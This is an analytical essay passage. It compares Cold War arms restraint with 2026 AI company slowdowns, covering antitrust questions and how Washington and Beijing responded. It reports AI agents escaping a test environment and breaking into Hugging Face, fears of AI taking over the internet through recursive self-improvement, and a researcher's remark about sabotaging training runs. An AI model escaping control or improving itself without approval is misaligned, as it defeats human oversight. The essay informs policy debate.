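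The agencies disagreed about how large the gap would be. In 1960 the CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, according to the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force forecast 200, and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force ran the American ICBM program and stood to gain from a large Soviet one, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. These interests may explain why the Air Force's forecast was the highest and the Army and Navy's the lowest, but they cannot explain why even the lowest was too high.

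In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers, in a document reproduced as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The CIA's forecast had been at least six times too high, and even the lowest forecast was at least double the new figure. The Soviets had found their first ICBM too cumbersome and had apparently decided around 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, their propaganda encouraged the world to think they had many. They did have 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of Western Europe, and the agencies had estimated that number correctly.

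In 1950, when Truman asked what the Soviets were able to do, the answer was a good guide to what they did. The same question would have misled a president in 1960. The Soviets could have built 150 ICBMs, and the agencies forecast that they would build about as many as they could, but the Soviets had a reason to wait that nobody in Washington could see.

Before 1960, American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Satellites began to return pictures in August 1960, and a year later American intelligence agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. The pictures changed most minds about how many launchers the Soviets had, though the head of Air Force intelligence still believed there were about 50.

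President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap and resisted demands for a much larger buildup. His restraint did not weaken the United States militarily, since there was no Soviet lead to overcome, but it gave John F. Kennedy an issue in the 1960 election, which Kennedy narrowly won. Kennedy then expanded the missile force and kept expanding it even after the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets spent most of the 1960s catching up.

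### The test moratorium

From early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had made separate public promises to stop but had no treaty. American critics feared that the Soviets would go on testing in secret underground, where people reading the instruments could easily mistake a small explosion for an earthquake.

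The Soviets do not seem to have done this. The list of tests that Russia published after the Cold War includes none from 1959 or 1960. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* recounts that Nikita Khrushchev decided in July 1961 to end the moratorium. Sakharov, by then a leading weapons designer, objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. Moscow announced the decision at the end of August and resumed testing on September 1. Dozens of tests followed in about two months, including one of some 50 megatons on October 30, the largest man-made explosion ever.

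It is debatable whether this was cheating. Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, although he promised to give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, had been testing since February 1960. But Khrushchev had said that the Soviet Union would not test again unless the Western powers did, and his officials kept negotiating in Geneva while his engineers prepared the new series of tests. American monitors detected the explosions at once but had not detected the preparations.

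The United States resumed testing underground within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a series in the atmosphere. The Soviets therefore had nearly eight months in which they alone could learn from large explosions. This was the main drawback of the moratorium, and it came more from the American laboratories not being ready to restart than from the pause itself. The American arsenal was still far larger, and nothing suggests that those months changed the balance. The moratorium also gave the world almost three years with hardly any new fallout. Two years after it collapsed, the same three governments signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

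### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He did not require the Soviets to do the same. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack well enough. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States kept only defensive research, such as vaccine work.

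The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that hid a new weapons program behind pharmaceutical and vaccine work. At its height the whole Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

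Very little of this could be verified at the time. Satellite photographs could show a suspicious building but not what was growing in its tanks. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Convincing evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the treaty's signing.

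Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were cheating too, and some of the scientists believed it. As in 1948, Moscow was partly competing with an American program that did not exist. This time the United States had publicly shut its program down and opened its main laboratory to other research, but that did not convince the Soviets. York had hoped that others would follow an American example, but the Soviet Union did not.

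Yet the United States seems to have lost almost nothing through its restraint. The Soviets could not threaten anyone with weapons they denied having, and no evidence has emerged that they gained any advantage from them. Their program was extremely dangerous, and anthrax that leaked from it killed people in Sverdlovsk, but an American stock of anthrax would not have reduced that danger. Vaccines and detectors might have helped, and the treaty allowed both.

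The General Advisory Committee had made the same argument in 1949 when it wrote that the United States could do without the Super because its atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Because of Truman's decision, nobody tested this. Nixon's decision tested a close equivalent for about twenty years, against a rival who cheated on a huge scale, and the argument held up. It depended, though, on the United States having another weapon that could do the same job, so a country that gave up its only means of answering a rival could not count on the same result.

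## What have AI companies done when a warning pointed to slowing down and rivals had not stopped?

President Nixon could give up biological weapons in 1969 because the United States still had nuclear ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have no such substitute. Both depend on selling access to frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models yet built, and could quickly lose customers if they fell behind. Google DeepMind has a richer parent company but competes in the same market. All three companies have said in writing that they would hold back a model under certain conditions. In 2026 warnings from their own tests and employees gave them reason to slow down while their rivals kept going.

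### What the companies had promised

Anthropic began with the firmest promise. In September 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their abilities, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024, it added a much broader exception based on what competitors did. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

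In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development even if competitors did not. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

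In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI said it would stop developing any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protection, because OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce the risk. To relax them, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more cautious than the rival.

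Google DeepMind's commitment was vaguer from the start. In May 2024 the company wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause further work or take other precautions. In February 2025 it began to describe some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if every relevant developer used them.

All three companies in effect argued that a careless rival lowers r, the share of the loss that acting prevents. This is true of a biological weapon that anyone can already make with help from a competitor's model, but not of an attack by a company's own agents after they escape from its test environment.

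Anthropic's remaining commitment is also weak in practice because it applies only if Anthropic is ahead. When the leading companies are a few months apart, each can easily decide that it is not the leader.

### OpenAI slows Astra

In a July 2026 statement about "pacing the frontier", employees of leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, was unsure whether to attribute the statement to the companies or only to some of their staff. The staff were well placed to know about the pressure, but they also wanted outside help, so they had some reason to emphasize how little one company could do.

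That month AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It said it was pausing some work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave the break-in and the evidence about Astra as the company's two reasons for taking more care.

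Liu (2026) gives the most detailed account of the slowdown in *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, a Chinese-language article for the business outlet Yicai. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. After two weeks, OpenAI resumed some of this work but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Heath (2026) similarly reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety.

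This was a unilateral pause, in which one company slows or stops while others continue. It came at an awkward time for OpenAI because, according to Liu, OpenAI's revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI investors were disappointed. The pause therefore counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone.

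However, the danger came from OpenAI's own models, so Anthropic's conduct made little difference to how much harm a pause could avert.

The slowdown also did not delay Astra for long. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first announcement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that on September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". (Alignment means making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend.) On September 8, OpenAI revealed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra.

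OpenAI may have fixed the problems by September 3, but outsiders had little way to check. Liu describes users who asked what evidence they could see apart from the company's own judgment. Some suspected that "safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since either reason would look the same from outside.

### Nine hours in September

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". That week Altman told his staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

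On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He also thought that the agents in the July incident could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet. He asked every company to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

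Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check safety practices and any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others.
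- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The only step Anthropic took alone, bringing in evaluators with badges and laptops, was the one that delayed it least. The evaluators may find problems that lead to a delay, but their presence does not slow a training run. Amodei left limits on speed, which would set companies back more, to the two steps that depended on other people. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

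His rivals responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). His essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators too. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

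None of the replies included a date, a limit or a training run that the company would postpone. A company can easily agree that everyone should slow down when nobody has defined what "slow" means. The public mood also made agreement attractive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid restrictions set by others.

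The episode still shows that the companies' fear of rivals was at least partly a fear that the others would not slow down. Four competitors said on the same day that they wanted a slower race. They disagreed less about whether to slow down than about how each could be sure the others would too. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that had written that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too.

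### Delays and new models

OpenAI paused again in September, reportedly for 11 days. Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote of the pause's "real competitive cost" in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30.

The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. He said Anthropic needed the time mainly to align the model better and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief could use to run a copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he gives the period as "from November to January" and says that no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,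 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei was willing to extend it.

Both companies released models that autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Slowdown or release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Announces that it is slowing Astra |
| August | OpenAI | Stops some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run |
| September 3 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
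| September | OpenAI | Pauses, reportedly for 11 days |
| November 5 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Cyber |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November to January | Anthropic | Delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks |

The releases do not prove that the delays were fake. Anthropic had almost certainly finished most of the work on Fable 5.2 before it postponed the next model, so customers would notice the delay only in 2027, if at all. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-6 Cyber, which finds security flaws in software, to a small number of approved customers at first (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

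But a delay that outsiders cannot see is hard to verify, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started. Embedded evaluators could help with this. Anthropic had begun working with some by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest follower were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead. An AI company can sell a new model as soon as it is ready, so a few weeks may matter more to it than the five months that Herbert York dismissed in the case of the hydrogen bomb. But even losing a quarter's sales would be much less serious than the military defeat that American leaders feared in 1950.

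Amodei had said that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks even two years would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but estimates that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development.

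Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait addresses recursive self-improvement directly, but researchers can presumably keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Amodei presented it as a small first step toward a speed limit.

He hopes that rivals will copy such measures. In his "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice, which attracts job candidates, and its competitors follow so as not to lose talent. Within hours of the September essay, Altman promised to admit evaluators, which fits this theory well. But the theory works best when a company gives up little by adopting the practice. If a company delays for six weeks, a rival that carries on gains six weeks on it, and would lose that advantage by copying the delay.

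Amodei also concedes that a company sets a more powerful example when it leads, but that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate.

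### Would an agreement be legal?

Companies that agree to slow down together risk violating American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Agreements to limit output are among the most suspect. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, regardless of any benefits, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

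On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They alleged that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Praising a rival's essay in public is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), federal courts have expected plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. Plaintiffs would probably also have to show that the agreement reduced or delayed what the companies offered. The November releases make that harder, and critics who doubt that the companies slowed down cite much the same facts.

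An actual agreement to pause would be legally riskier for the companies. Good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from American engineers, who had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to unsafe work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one they consider dangerous, but an antitrust court might not accept their view of the danger.

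Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to make it possible for the companies to set limits together. Altman welcomed federal standards but said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's later position was closer to Amodei's. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by the labs, combined with government measures to help them monitor and coordinate.

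Both men were right about different things. Any company can postpone its own training run, publish its safety research or lobby for regulation without an antitrust exemption. Agreeing with a competitor on how long each will wait carries a much greater antitrust risk. Antitrust law can therefore explain why the companies did not arrange a joint pause in September, but not why any of them failed to slow down alone.

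Lawyers and economists have suggested ways around the problem. Another article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. An article in ProMarket points out that companies can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned collaboration, but warns that a safety coalition could become cover for a cartel.

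These ideas suit shared research better than a pause. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, argues in comments on an inquiry the two agencies opened in February 2026 that regulators should ask whether a collaboration restricts output or suppresses innovation, among other harms. A joint pause would deliberately do both. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject any exemption and call the industry's request for one "a ruse".

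### Do the calls serve the leaders?

Many critics thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic's position. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the September essay made the case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, compares the company to a drugmaker that designs rules so costly for generic drugs that none reach the market. If the government could block any model that failed a safety test, companies that give their models away might struggle most, because they cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it.

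Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content. This is a fair reply for a measure such as embedded evaluators, which would burden only frontier companies, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a rule that slows those companies equally leaves them in the same order. Amodei wrote in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He thought this made the plan practical, but it was why his critics distrusted it.

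Self-interest explains OpenAI's support less well, since it was behind Anthropic in revenue and had less to gain from preserving the existing order. It had other motives. Siegler mentions that cynics attribute the slowdown to runaway spending or a shortage of computing power, and by September OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save capacity. A company short of computing power gives up less by postponing a training run. That lowers C, the cost of acting, and makes a pause more likely, but the pause is still real.

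David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their calls for a slowdown were a bid to shape regulation in their own favor. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's 11-day pause partly meet his challenge, although both companies decided for themselves how much to give up.

OpenAI said in September that it would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, though disappointing revenue may have made waiting easier. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering in November and announced the training delay less than two weeks later. The political scientist Dave Karpf had written in September in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic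 IPO".

A company's lobbying may be better evidence of its motives than its essays. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, noted that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals should welcome a rule that binds all of them, so opposition to such a rule needs another explanation. The company might object to a bill's details, for example if the bill duplicated other requirements.

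Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He concludes that the leading company should not set the pace for everyone. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks, whereas an evaluator invited by Anthropic can report a problem but cannot make the company stop.

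## How did Washington and Beijing answer the calls to slow AI down?

Unlike an invited evaluator, a government can make an AI company stop. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies said they wanted the AI race to slow down, but neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to slow it. American officials mostly answered that China would not slow down if the United States did. Chinese state media answered that the Americans wanted to hold China back. Still, by the end of the month, the two presidents had agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

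### The China argument before 2026

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) breaks the American argument into four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China will not; therefore America cannot. Anyone who accepts the first step has accepted the warning, so in this form the argument is only about what America would lose by heeding it.

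The argument is older than the current warnings. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors". He was defending his company against privacy rules, not responding to warnings about AI catastrophes.

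Companies later used the same argument against safety rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and gave the race as a reason to build data centers faster and to relax copyright limits on training data.

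This is good evidence that companies found the argument useful, but weaker evidence that it determined any outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. A claim is also not false just because a lobbyist has an interest in it. Transformer grants that some people who talk about a race have legitimate concerns. Its article was also written by a critic of the race story, who has co-written a paper on the subject.

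The argument has also supported opposite policies. Officials under President Joe Biden took the race as a reason to cut China off from advanced chips in October 2022. Nvidia, which makes the chips, and David Sacks, President Donald Trump's chief AI adviser at the time, took it as a reason to sell them, so that Chinese companies would depend on American hardware. In January 2025, Sacks also used the argument against regulation, defending Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order by saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

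In May 2025, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if the United States paused and China did not. He treated this as an open question, but the officials who made the same argument sixteen months later were much more certain.

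### What American officials said in September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke first, on September 8, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

Bessent objected only to the consequences of slowing AI down and did not say that the researchers were wrong about the danger. In the decision rule's terms, he put C, the cost of acting, above anything that acting could save, so better evidence about the danger would not change his mind.

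Trump disputed the warning and cited competition with China. On September 13, the day after Dario Amodei's essay appeared, reporters at Trump's golf course in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him as saying that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins".

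If the harms will not happen, there is no reason to slow AI down, regardless of what China does, so Trump's first reason made his second unnecessary. It also left him more room than Bessent to change his mind, because new evidence could persuade him that the harms were real. By November, his tone on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) had changed.

Sacks, who had left the administration by then, challenged the companies to slow down voluntarily but told them not to expect antitrust protection if they did so together. He questioned their motives but did not dispute the danger, nor did he directly dispute what would be lost by slowing down. His challenge is hard to reconcile with what he had said in 2025, because if a slower American industry would hand the lead to China, he should have urged the companies not to slow down at all. Perhaps he did not expect them to accept the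 challenge.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on September 15 that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, citing Reuters). He was objecting to the consequences of a moratorium, but he also said that AI companies could regulate themselves, which is closer to doubting that the danger calls for government action. But more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed the July petition asking the government to help them pace development.

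Bessent and Johnson also rejected something more drastic than the companies had requested. They spoke of a pause and a moratorium, but Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training. Neither explained why the United States, which Trump said was ahead, would lose the race under a modest speed limit.

The administration was open to some kinds of restraint. In early August it had set up a voluntary pre-release security review of advanced models. It had also pressured Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. That must have hurt an American company, but it also kept the models away from Chinese hackers, so officials had no reason to fear that a rival would gain.

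### Beijing's reply

Chinese readers could follow the American warnings. On September 10 the website Guangming Online carried a report by Global Times, a state newspaper, that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in a blog post on how the Chinese and American press were covering AI doomsday warnings.

Three days later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay of his own. He listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen did not mention human extinction. He put social stability first and cyber threats second. His concern about stability was over deepfakes and influence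 operations. Chen was clearly worried about AI, but slowing frontier development would do little about his first concern, because anyone can make a deepfake with cheap models that already exist.

On September 14, China's foreign ministry responded directly to the calls to slow AI down. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. He criticized the warning's tone but did not say whether it was true.

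State media focused on motives. In Qi's article for Global Times, Chinese analysts said that Amodei and the officials who rebuffed him both wanted to keep the United States ahead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that when a leader finds it harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". The newspaper cited Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

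This suspicion had some basis in Amodei's essay. He had also asked the US government to tighten export controls on chips and to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies would have slowed by agreement while China lost some of what it needed to catch up. Even an equal slowdown would have preserved the American lead. Stalin had interpreted the American plan for international control of atomic energy similarly.

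Ma's prediction that "no company will actually slow down" was less convincing. OpenAI and Anthropic later slowed down, though only for weeks. A second Global Times article, *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), accused the companies of seeking market dominance and pointed out that they were still adding computing power and models. It acknowledged that legitimate safety concerns needed global discussion.

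Some Chinese engineers reason as Bessent does. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training runs, "other companies' models would develop all the same". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates the post and reports that it went viral. Liu was writing about AI taking over his own work rather than about catastrophe. He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone cheaply.

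### Who in China favors limits?

The most striking Chinese warning came in November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. In *How to Respond to the Real-World Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The article added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not expect, which could even threaten human survival.

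*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it. The article does not call for slowing AI down. In it, Qing Yuan complains that "certain countries" have politicized the technology through export controls and exclusive clubs, and that this has eroded the trust needed for cooperation.

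A follow-up on the journal's website, *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), calls for safety red lines, systems for risk warning and emergency response, and permanent human control over AI. It also recommends that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. That may be realistic, but it is a slow response to a danger that, according to the journal, might end in human extinction.

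Several Chinese scientists have asked for more. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, signed a statement on red lines for AI with Chinese and Western colleagues. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In January 2026 the party's main newspaper also published a dialogue between Peng and Zeng (2026), *Why Is the World Paying Attention to Superintelligence?* Zeng Yi heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

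Gao Wen gave the clearest Chinese rejection of the American calls on December 2, at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said. He did not want restrictions that hindered AI "simply because of one concern or another", according to Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

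Gao objected to what a slowdown would sacrifice, but he did accept some limits. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relays the South China Morning Post's account of the panel, where Gao said that any restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei is worried about much the same systems, and in his November essay he proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The two men disagree more about how broad a limit should be than about whether to have one.

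Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, raised a problem for Gao's approach when he warned that even the top developers might be unable to predict when a model would exceed its limits. If so, regulators could not wait and restrict only the dangerous systems, because nobody could identify them in time. That would be a reason to slow development more generally, though Xue is not reported to have said so.

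Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and he wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

Gao and Gong advise the government but do not make its decisions. Xinhua, the official news agency, omitted their dispute with the Americans from its report on the forum, *Experts and Scholars Gather in Hong Kong to Discuss Global AI Governance* (Xie, 2026). China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though the government confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. Chinese companies show little sign of holding back. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

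### What the two governments agreed

The two governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

Trump and Xi Jinping revived the talks when they met in May 2026. Bessent said afterward that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks (Quartz, 2026). Both countries shared this interest, and it required neither to slow down. By July the two sides were planning to meet in September instead, and this time the Chinese wanted technical discussions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the negotiators to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier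 model.

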